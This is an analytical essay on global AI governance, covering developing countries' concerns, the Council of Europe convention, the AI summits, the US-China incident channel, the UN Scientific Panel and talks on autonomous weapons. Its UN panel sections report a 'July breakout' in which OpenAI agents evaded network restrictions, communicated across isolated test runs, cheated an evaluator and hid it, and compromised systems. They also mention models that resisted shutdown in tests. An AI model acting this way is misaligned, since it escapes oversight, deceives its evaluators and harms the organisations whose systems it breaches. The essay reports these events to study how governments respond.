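Tony Oweke represented the bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, he argues that all the existing standards, resolutions, principles and summits, and the Council of Europe convention, suffer from limited scope, exclusivity or a lack of enforcement, and some from all three. He does not describe how the diplomats settled particular clauses.

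The Group of 77 puts access first in its official statements, but Oweke's own examples are present harms. Cancer-detection systems trained on data from rich countries misdiagnose patients elsewhere, partly because the data included few people with darker skin. Border officials in Europe use AI to judge whether asylum seekers are telling the truth, which could send some of them back to persecution. He argues that, for most countries, the effects of AI will depend less on "theoretical capabilities developed in a lab" than on how institutions use the systems.

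That remark leaves frontier risk outside his main concern. But he also complains that governments know little about, and have little influence over, how foreign companies develop the systems their citizens use. Abungu and colleagues used nearly the same complaint to argue that poorer countries should press frontier laboratories before they release a model. A government that shares Oweke's view could support pre-release testing without deciding whether it believes in the risk of loss of control.

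*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a United Nations report, supports his complaint about exclusivity. It found that 118 countries had taken part in none of the seven major AI initiatives, which included the Bletchley Declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe convention. These 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, while all 29 members of the Western group had taken part in at least one initiative. The only text that names loss of control came from one of these initiatives, so most developing states have never had to decide whether to accept the phrase.

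### The one binding text

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, completed its convention on AI in May 2024. The parties must take measures to respect human dignity, equality and the ban on discrimination. In the preamble they oppose the use of AI for repression, including unlawful surveillance. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that are incompatible with human rights. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members.

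This is the strongest legal text on present harm among the seven, but it does not address loss of control or access between countries. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to draft it, but no African state did.

Governments weakened the convention's binding protections against present harm during the talks. The main rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". This option covers most of what American technology companies do. Press reports at the time attributed it mainly to the United States, which is home to frontier AI labs, with support from Britain, Canada and a few others. The parties may also exempt activities that protect national security, and the convention does not cover national defence.

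The convention's human rights rules could still, almost by accident, cover some failures to contain frontier AI during testing. The convention exempts research on unreleased systems, unless developers test them in ways that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents were being tested during the July 2026 breakout. If such agents had taken people's private data, a lawyer could argue that the exemption did not apply and that the convention covered the test. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, and a state that had chosen "other appropriate measures" for private companies would have more room to disagree.

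### Paris and New Delhi

In the statement from France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, the signatories listed making AI accessible as their first priority. They praised the safety work of the earlier Bletchley and Seoul summits but did not mention catastrophe or loss of control. They addressed present harms only slightly more, through a general commitment to AI that respects human rights. They also promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to reliable information.

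The two governments that refused to sign had different complaints. Britain said the statement did not adequately address national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance. The American vice president, JD Vance, complained of too much caution. Siddiqui and colleagues quote him as saying, "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety." A count of signatures would therefore group a government that wanted more about dangerous AI with one that wanted less.

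The United States came back for the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the first in the series hosted by a developing country, and signed the declaration along with Britain, China and most of the large developing states. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government could still sign because the declaration relies on voluntary measures. The declaration describes safety mainly as security and trust, and most of the text is about spreading AI's benefits through skills, science and shared resources.

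References to catastrophe disappeared as the number of signatories grew, from 28 countries at Bletchley to about 60 countries and organisations in Paris and nearly 90 in New Delhi. There is little evidence that developing states asked for the change. France and India, as hosts, chose the themes, and a new American administration that disliked the vocabulary of safety took office in January 2025, between the second and third summits. Those two causes could explain the whole change. The Paris and New Delhi texts date from before the July breakout, so neither shows what the same governments would accept now.

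### How much a phrase in a non-binding text proves

One objection to this comparison is that naming a risk does not oblige a government to act on it. Natorski classes most international commitments on AI as soft law, meaning promises that no court can enforce. A diplomat can add "bias" to a paragraph on frontier models, or "control" to a paragraph on inclusion, and the governments that sign will carry on as before. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that many researchers think existing efforts fall short, and notes that many of the initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles.

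Governments named both risks in only one of seven attempts. If doing so had no drawbacks, as the objection assumes, they would do it nearly every time to please everyone in the room. Some have also refused non-binding texts. The United States rejected the Paris statement, and China, which had signed at Bletchley, stayed out of the intergovernmental statement at Seoul in 2024. Governments evidently see drawbacks in agreeing to some wording, perhaps because campaigners, courts and other diplomats quote it back at them later.

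The Bletchley Declaration is better evidence that a shared coalition is possible than a sceptic would allow, because 28 governments, including the United States and China, the two that matter most for frontier AI, accepted language on catastrophic harm that many of them have since avoided. That agreement also makes the omission of loss of control from later texts more significant. A sponsor's choice of subject explains some of these omissions, as with China's resolution on capacity-building, but governments drafted the Global Digital Compact to cover digital technology as a whole and still did not agree to name loss of control.

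The objection is right about what happened after Bletchley. Companies from several countries, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made safety pledges at Seoul, and governments set up institutes to test frontier models. No comparable programme on discrimination followed, although the signatories had called bias and privacy "critically important". A phrase in an agreed text seems to matter when someone funds work on it and schedules meetings about it. By that measure, the declaration was an agreement about frontier safety in which the signatories also acknowledged other concerns.

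Only one of the seven texts covers both present harms and catastrophe, and it is not binding. The only binding text covers present harms alone. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but a coalition that agreed on a binding text covering both would be the first to do so for civilian AI.

### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

The most important agreement on frontier AI in 2026 was between the United States and China. President Trump and President Xi first took up talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May. In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

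This arrangement has modest legal status. Each government announced it in its own statement, the United States through a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. According to the same report, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces, but neither statement mentions one for the AI channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending "without a formal AI agreement".

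The US and Chinese governments use different names for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on the American term. The difference probably has no practical effect, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but an official deciding whether an event counted as an "SI incident" would want a definition.

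Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, gave the fullest account of the channel's purpose in a speech on 10 November. The United States and China would share ways of testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to exchange methods for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to the same article.

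A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next AI dialogue as due that month.

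The US-China dialogue on AI could fail for bureaucratic reasons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that at the 2024 Geneva talks on AI, the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that unless both governments have agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

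The channel fits the catastrophe framing, and its most likely use is for an event like the July breakout. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents from the United States and China and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The areas of strongest agreement included users' need to know how a system works, which is a present-harm concern. The documents were collected in April 2024, and the Trump administration has since revoked the most important American one. Even so, the two governments had enough in common to discuss some present harms, but they chose to begin with serious incidents. Economic officials prepared the agreement, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, so officials who deal with discrimination were perhaps never likely to shape it.

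Developing states have no announced part in the channel. Suppose an American company's agent broke into the computers of Zambia's electricity utility. The US government could use the channel to tell China's, but the arrangement doesn't require either government to tell Zambia's. Rich allies are in the same position. Australia, whose health database an OpenAI agent had accessed, is not a party either. Brookings lists extending the talks to international cooperation among the open questions.

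States excluded from the arrangement may still gain from it. The invented bargain between states A and B failed because state C, which hosted the laboratories, had not agreed to it. Here the two host governments are talking to each other, and if an early warning stops a dangerous agent, people in Zambia benefit without having negotiated anything. But states that benefit by luck have no say in the terms. Developing governments could reasonably ask for copies of the alerts that concern their own systems, or for summaries to go to a UN body. That would be a small request, since both host governments say they want to spread the benefits of AI.

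China has meanwhile dealt with developing states separately, forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (Asia Times, 2026). It therefore discusses AI incidents with Washington and access to AI with developing states. Like China's training programmes, these partnerships make it harder to use issue linkage to win developing states' support on frontier safety.

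In Caixin in November 2026, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Of the possible topics, this would help third countries most, since nearly all of them use models that American or Chinese companies release. A government receives an alert after damage has begun, but requiring developers to test for weak safeguards in Hausa or Khmer could prevent some of that damage.

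### Groups of like-minded states

Smaller groups of governments have also worked on frontier AI since Bletchley. The day after the declaration, ten countries and the European Union met leading AI companies to discuss testing models before and after release. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China, India, Brazil and the three African states signed the declaration but are not on this list, which includes only one member of the Group of 77, Singapore.

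Twenty-eight countries agreed on a description of the risks, and ten of them discussed the practical work with the companies. The smaller meeting produced a chair's statement, which records what the participants recognised and creates no obligation. Excluding the other states still mattered, because they had welcomed "capacity building" on Wednesday but were absent on Thursday when the smaller group discussed who would test the models.

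The network of government AI safety institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 was slightly broader. Kenya joined as its only African member, and China did not belong. Membership is more useful to Kenya than signing a text, because officials who run joint tests learn to judge models for themselves. Those skills help address both present harms and catastrophe, since the same staff could later examine a credit-scoring system.

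The newest initiative, the Finnish and Norwegian Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, is a political appeal, because its supporters have not set up an international institution or accepted new duties. The 22 leaders who backed it at launch represent about a ninth of the UN's members. The terms on which developing states could join an institution, and whether they would have a vote, have yet to be negotiated.

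Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which any developer that uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model would face compulsory audits. A network of national safety institutes could pause the work if the risk was too great. The institutes they listed at the time were in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, so the inspectors would come almost entirely from rich countries. Their review leaves out inequality, the environment and the labour market because the treaty proposals they examined do not apply to them.

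One of the proposals reviewed sets the threshold at 10²¹ arithmetic operations and another at 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading model of 2020, with roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Under the lower threshold, a start-up in Lagos or Karachi would need permission to train a model with a three-hundredth of GPT-3's computation. Under the higher one, it could use about thirty times GPT-3's computation before facing inspection.

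Pakistan's fear of gatekeeping would be justified in the first case and much less justified in the second. The proposal with the lower threshold does include a partial safeguard, since the treaty's parties would meet in Geneva every year to review the threshold. A developing state that joined early could argue for a higher one, while a state that stayed outside would have to accept whatever the members chose.

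## How the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue handle both concerns

Developing states can get a hearing on frontier AI without waiting for a treaty. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies through resolution 79/325, as governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact a year earlier. Neither body can make rules. Scientists on the Scientific Panel assess the evidence on AI, which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners then discuss at the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting open to every UN member.

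### The Panel's members and the limits on its work

The Panel's 40 members do not represent their governments. The United Nations drew them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in a recorded vote. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight are from Africa, and 19 are from China or other Group of 77 countries. One co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, is known for warning of AI catastrophe. The other, Maria Ressa, is the journalist who announced the red lines call, and much of her work concerns disinformation, a present harm.

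Scientists from eight African countries had to decide whether to accept the phrase "loss of control", a choice most African governments had never faced. Their answer doesn't bind their governments, but it shows whether experts from outside rich countries reject the idea.

The Panel's members write an annual report and shorter thematic briefs on pressing subjects. They present the report at the Dialogue and update the Assembly up to twice a year, according to a United Nations transcript. Governments can influence the Panel because its members have promised to consider the Dialogue's results and take on tasks that states set. For example, a bloc could ask for a brief on discrimination.

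The members describe their work as relevant to policy without prescribing it, much as the UN's climate panel does. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, whereas the AI Panel's members kept full discretion over their report and needed only broad agreement among themselves. Because no government has accepted the wording, the report cannot meet the second test of a coalition, namely that governments agree on a text naming both concerns.

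The Assembly also confined both bodies to non-military uses of AI. This excludes autonomous weapons, the subject on which the two concerns overlap most. The misuse of chemical and biological technology also falls outside the Panel's mandate when it involves the military. Guterres complained about this boundary when he opened the Dialogue, saying "AI does not respect that line," according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, and he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

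### What the first report covers

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. The report groups its main findings under eight headings, and the table sorts these by the concern each one mostly covers.

| Finding | Main concern |
|---|---|
| AI is advancing faster than people can measure or govern it | Mixed: weak testing, secrecy, deceptive models |
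| A handful of companies and countries train frontier models | Access |
| AI's resources and results are uneven across regions and languages | Access, with some discussion of bias |
| The AI divide includes influence over how developers build AI | Access |
| AI needs skills and institutions around it to be useful | Access |
| AI agents are a step change for governance | Loss of control and cyberattacks |
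| AI can erode a shared sense of reality | Present harm |
| AI is changing human rights, including children's rights | Present harm |

Four of the eight findings are mainly about access, two about present harm and one about the dangers of AI agents. The sorting is rough because the discussion of concentrated power also covers surveillance and threats to democracy.

On access, the members report that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. They argue that a country can gain access to foreign models and still lose practical control over the standards and safeguards built into them. Their view is close to Mia Mottley's demand that every state help shape the rules. One remedy they suggest is national and regional AI safety institutes, which would let poorer countries test the models they import.

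Most of the present harms they describe come from chatbots and fake images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025. Several lawsuits allege that companion chatbots contributed to suicides. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned the word "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Discrimination by algorithms gets only a few sentences, although it is one of the main complaints of human rights groups.

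The phrase "loss of control" occurs five times in the main text. The members write that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately. They give two main reasons. First, models in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and some can tell when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it seems. Second, developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, which could speed up progress and make systems harder to control. The members do not mention human extinction.

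The members also link the two concerns by listing bias, deception, sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users) and loss of control together as prominent alignment risks, much as Bengio did in the Security Council in 2025. A government worried about chatbots' effects on teenagers would then have a reason to fund research that also makes AI agents easier to control.

The link is weaker for other present harms. A bank's loan software may discriminate because its data record decades of unfair lending, and research on keeping agents under control would do little about that. The members say their main topic is general-purpose AI, which helps explain why the overlap looks so large.

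Their discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, raises the same conflict as Delangue's call for open-source AI. A country that runs such a model can keep its sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot cut off its access, but the developer can also do almost nothing to stop someone from removing the safeguards. The members want capacity-building and safety tests before publication, but they do not say who should decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

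Reuters' story, which Business Standard ran as *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), opened with the report's most frightening warning, that nobody can guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A reader who saw only the headline would not learn that half of the report's main findings concern access. Here journalists let catastrophe crowd out subjects to which the Panel's members had given more room.

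### A report of resistance inside the Panel

Two months earlier, in May, a slide deck had suggested that the panel's members would leave loss of control out of their report. Jerome Glenn, who leads the Millennium Project, a futures research group, prepared the deck, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), for a council of former presidents of the General Assembly. According to one slide, which Glenn attributes to Bengio, members cared much more about current harms, inequality, human rights, the Global South and the environment, and both academics and members with industry ties were resisting anything more hypothetical. The report would mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that could plausibly result.

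The published report contradicts the slide's last prediction, that the members would omit the connection between deception and loss of control. The members wrote that deception is relevant to loss-of-control scenarios, and they listed loss of control as the first risk under their finding on AI agents.

The rest of the account fits the report better. Access and present harm do get more space. The executive summary mentions "catastrophic outcomes" and the lack of reliable methods for keeping control of autonomous systems, but it never uses the phrase "loss of control". Members who disliked the phrase might have kept it out of the summary, which is the most widely read part, or the drafters might have preferred plainer words. Glenn's slide is a second-hand description of a draft, and he had a reason to stress the resistance because he wants the UN to negotiate a convention on artificial general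 intelligence. Without the drafts, nobody outside the Panel can tell who objected to what.

If there was resistance, the Panel's rules probably helped the phrase survive. Members needed only broad agreement to publish, so a minority could not block a sentence. When diplomats work by consensus, any one of them can, which may be one reason why none of the Assembly's 2024 texts on AI mention loss of control.

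### The brief on the July breakout

By September the balance had changed. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which dealt entirely with the breakout of OpenAI's agents. According to the brief, the episode ran from May to July. The agents got around network restrictions and communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

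The panel's members define loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Bengio named three conditions for it in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): a goal that conflicts with human intentions, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the breakout. The members trace the conflicting goal to training, in which developers reward a system for good results. A system can learn to exploit a loophole to collect the reward without doing the task, or to interfere with whatever measures its success.

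The members gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and they noted that stopping the agents in this case does not prove people could stop more capable ones. They made no recommendations, but they reviewed methods from aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. They observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. That is a good argument for a wider reporting system than the channel between Washington and Beijing, which no other government can use.

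In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), who are concerned with corporate accountability, strongly objected to the Panel's choice of subject. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist, sat on the UN advisory body that had proposed a scientific panel. The three ask why the Panel took up this incident first and treated it as a new kind of risk, when the cause was a company's poor security and weak oversight. In their view the system "did exactly what it was built to do", because OpenAI gave it a fixed goal and removed the legitimate ways to reach it. They fear that talk of a runaway model shifts blame from the company to the machine. They also find the Panel's workings opaque.

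This is partly a disagreement over words. Safety researchers call a system misaligned when it does what its training rewarded, against the wishes of the people who trained it. The members attribute such behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. Tucker and colleagues also warn, sensibly, against reading intentions into the text that agents produce, but the Panel's definition of loss of control does not depend on intentions, and agents that people cannot stop are a problem whether or not they have any.

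The two sides differ over the remedy. Tucker and colleagues think corporate liability is enough reason to act and avoids a contested story about catastrophe. The Panel's members accept liability as an established tool but doubt it is sufficient, because courts may struggle to decide what caused the damage or what counts as reasonable care, and the losses may exceed what any company can pay. Their doubt is strongest for the worst cases. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over a break-in, but compensation would mean little after an agent had disabled several countries' power grids.

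Both groups could still support liability for most cases. Campaigners against present harm want companies to answer for what their products do, and people who fear catastrophe want unsafe testing to cost laboratories money. Participants at the civil society meeting in Geneva also asked for liability. Governments could support the same law whether or not they accept the Panel's account of misalignment.

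The complaint about priorities is harder to answer. The Panel's preliminary report had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules as possible subjects for briefs, but the Panel covered the breakout first. Its forty part-time scientists can write only a few briefs a year, so this is a small example of competition for attention inside a UN body. But one brief doesn't establish a pattern, and an incident of this size was an obvious choice in the week that world leaders gathered in New York. A brief on child safety before the next Dialogue would partly answer the complaint.

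### What the co-chairs recorded in Geneva

More than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to the co-chairs' summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The early figure was lower, at about 2,200 participants from more than 100 countries. By either count, most of the countries left out of earlier initiatives could now attend.

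The organisers divided the discussion into four themes, with a government and a stakeholder co-chairing each (Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*). The themes were AI's opportunities and implications, AI divides, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and human rights. Loss of control fitted most naturally under the third, but the programme subtitled that theme "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", which concerns how different countries' rules fit together (Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*). The organisers put human oversight, the usual safeguard against loss of control, under human rights.

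At the end the co-chairs listed four areas of "emerging convergence" in the Co-Chairs' Summary:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Persistent divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Everyone must consider human rights throughout AI's life cycle, and in particular protect children from harm.
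- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so states need closer cooperation and "interoperable" approaches.

None of the four points mentions loss of control or frontier AI. Three of them correspond to the themes on opportunities, divides and human rights. No point covers the safety theme, and the closest reference to it is the word "interoperable" in the fourth. The delegates discussed safety for a whole session, but the co-chairs did not list any danger from advanced systems among the areas where views were converging.

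Present harm did only a little better. The co-chairs singled out harm to children but did not name discrimination, surveillance or any use of AI that governments should ban, although the five civil society coalitions had wanted them to. They gave by far the most detail on access. The civilian texts that governments agreed between 2024 and 2026 show a similar pattern, probably because in both cases most delegations wanted access to AI and few objected to anyone else having it.

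The omission of loss of control by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, should be read with caution. They recorded their own observations in words that governments did not negotiate, and the meeting took place eleven weeks before the Panel's brief on the breakout. Delegates at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will have both that brief and the Panel's next annual report, according to a UN announcement that the blog beSpacific reposted. If the co-chairs leave out loss of control again, lack of evidence will be a poor explanation.

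### The child safety pledge

Guterres covered more ground than the co-chairs. In his opening speech he set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. On safety, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks. On red lines, he said that AI must never strip away dignity or entrench discrimination, and that humans must make the important decisions in justice, health care and policing. He therefore connected both concerns in one speech. He did not use the phrase "loss of control", but came closest to it when he said that institutions "are not ready for machines that decide".

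He spent most of the passage on safety on children. He proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for companies:

- They should not deploy a system that children can reach without child-specific tests and independent oversight.
- They should not let their AI make sexual images of children, and they should detect, report and remove such images.
- Their systems must stop and connect a child to human help when the child shows signs of distress.

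The first rule matters beyond child safety because children can reach almost any popular chatbot, so it would cover many general-purpose models before release. An independent tester with the right to examine a model for harm to children would already have the staff and access needed to examine it for help with weapons. Few politicians would publicly oppose protecting children. People who fear catastrophe could probably establish outside testing sooner by supporting the pledge than by asking for a licensing system.

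The overlap has limits. The agents in the July breakout were running inside OpenAI's tests, where no child could reach them, so the pledge would not have applied. A company could also satisfy the first rule by keeping children off its strongest models. The pledge is voluntary unless governments write its rules into their laws.

### Whether the proposed fund could buy limits on frontier AI

On capacity, Guterres said he would soon make recommendations to the General Assembly on a Global Fund for AI, which would help countries in every region afford computing, data and training. He said private investment in AI infrastructure had reached nearly half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and called public spending on AI capacity for developing countries a rounding error by comparison. He also announced that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network.

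Guterres asked for baselines on frontier AI in the same speech, so a negotiator could try to link the fund and the baselines in one package. There is demand for the money. The Group of 77 wants new voluntary financing, the Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister backed a fund in September, and the Panel's members wrote that one might help. But Guterres did not make the fund conditional on the baselines. If donors added that condition later, governments that had welcomed the fund would have reason to see it as the gatekeeping that Pakistan warned about.

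A larger difficulty is that the fund would pay countries with no frontier laboratory, while the limits would fall on companies in the United States and China. If the fund bought computing power, much of its money would probably go to Nvidia, an American company that the Panel reports has at least 80 per cent of the market for designing AI chips. That gives the American government a reason to like the fund but no reason to accept limits in return.

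Developing states also could not rely on the payments, since donors to a voluntary fund can pay late, as the climate talks showed. China and the United States weaken the bargain further by offering training and technology without conditions.

The fund looks more useful as part of a smaller package. Donors could set aside a share of it for the national safety institutes that the Panel's members suggest, and the institutes could agree to use common tests and share incident reports. A tester in Nairobi could check whether a chatbot's safeguards work in Swahili and whether a hospital's software misdiagnoses darker-skinned patients, and could also pass evidence of a dangerous AI agent to the other institutes. Poorer countries would get skills they want anyway, and donors who fear catastrophe would get more people looking for warning signs.

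This package would not slow any laboratory. It would also need careful wording, because a finance ministry given the choice would probably spend all the money on data centres. But it does not need American or Chinese consent, and the Assembly could write the institutes into the fund's terms when it considers Guterres's recommendations.

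## Talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

Governments discuss weapons separately from civilian AI, mainly in Geneva, where the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have long debated rules for autonomous weapons. No other UN negotiation on AI has a better chance of uniting people who worry about present harm with people who worry about catastrophe, because both groups ask for real human control over any decision to use force.

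A sentry gun that automatically shot enemy soldiers and never made a mistake would be unlikely to start a war, but many people would still object that a machine had decided to kill a human being. A swarm of drones that attacked only unstaffed radar stations might never kill anybody, but if it misread a signal and destroyed a nuclear-armed neighbour's radar, it could start a war that no leader had chosen. A rule that a commander must choose each target would address both problems.

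The partners could still disagree about how much control is enough. Someone who objects to the sentry gun on grounds of dignity wants a ban on all machines that target people, even reliable ones. Someone who fears escalation could accept a reliable sentry gun but would want strict limits on the drones. A treaty that satisfied both would need at least two prohibitions, and each partner might be tempted to settle for the one it cares about.

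### Dignity, bias and the arms race

The argument from human dignity reached the UN through human rights law. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote that "machines lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. Stop Killer Robots launched its campaign for a ban that spring, and the British group Article 36 supplied the phrase "meaningful human control", which many governments have since used.

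The Holy See has taken part in the Geneva talks since their first meeting. Pope Francis stated its position to G7 leaders in June 2024: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." In January 2025 two Vatican departments added a concern about catastrophe in *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI. They objected that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment, and also took seriously some researchers' fear that such weapons pose an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity.

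At the Geneva talks in 2018, the African Group made the moral case in stronger language, calling it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience" to let machines decide who lives or dies. Governments then demanded a treaty at regional conferences. In the Belén Communiqué of February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments said that meaningful human control was needed to prevent the further dehumanisation of war, and they agreed to press for binding prohibitions and regulations. Caribbean governments adopted their own declaration that September. West African governments, meeting in Sierra Leone in April 2024, also called for a binding treaty in the Freetown Communiqué. Few of these governments could build advanced autonomous weapons, and many already struggle with smuggled guns, so they had practical as well as moral reasons to want a treaty.

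Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, like the sentry gun, and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, which is the main worry about the drones. It recommends limits on the rest. In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and António Guterres issued a joint appeal that called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line that the world was close to crossing, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

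Stop Killer Robots connects autonomous weapons to civilian AI through the idea of digital dehumanisation, in which technology reduces people to data that others use to make decisions that harm them. Examples include welfare software that flags a family for fraud and a police system that ranks neighbourhoods by expected crime. An autonomous weapon that matches a person to a target profile is the extreme case. Stop Killer Robots also warns on its website that such weapons could reinforce racial bias. For instance, a sensor trained mostly on lighter-skinned faces might misidentify other people more often, and the mistake could be fatal.

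People who fear AI catastrophe joined the campaign separately. In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter, released by the Future of Life Institute, that warned of a global arms race and compared autonomous weapons to the Kalashnikov rifle because they would be cheap to mass-produce. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", using a phrase that human rights campaigners had begun using about two years earlier.

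### The experts' draft rules

Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which any party to the convention may attend, has tried to write down what states agree on. By December 2025 it had a working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), which describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The draft opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

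Negotiators spent much of 2025 on two pieces of wording, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. One was the word "lethal" in the description. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping it, pointing out that it appears in the group's mandate and title. If the word stays, the owner of the radar-hunting drones might claim that a weapon aimed at equipment falls outside the rules.

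The other dispute was over the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The American military's directive, first issued in 2012, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise judgment by approving a weapon's settings before launch, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still intervene afterwards, which is what people who fear escalation want most.

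By March 2026 more than 70 states, including a group of African ones, were ready to negotiate on the draft, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, published by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. American and Russian opposition nearly defeated it in September. On the morning of the final session, 4 September, three diplomats told Reuters reporter Le Poidevin that they doubted the meeting would agree, but it did so that day. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later presented the report as the product of three years' work.

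The fullest account of the agreed "elements" is in the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The experts listed these measures for complying with the laws of war:

- operate the weapons under responsible human command and control;
- set suitable limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area;
- make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable a weapon;
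- guard against bias in data and AI models, and against people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

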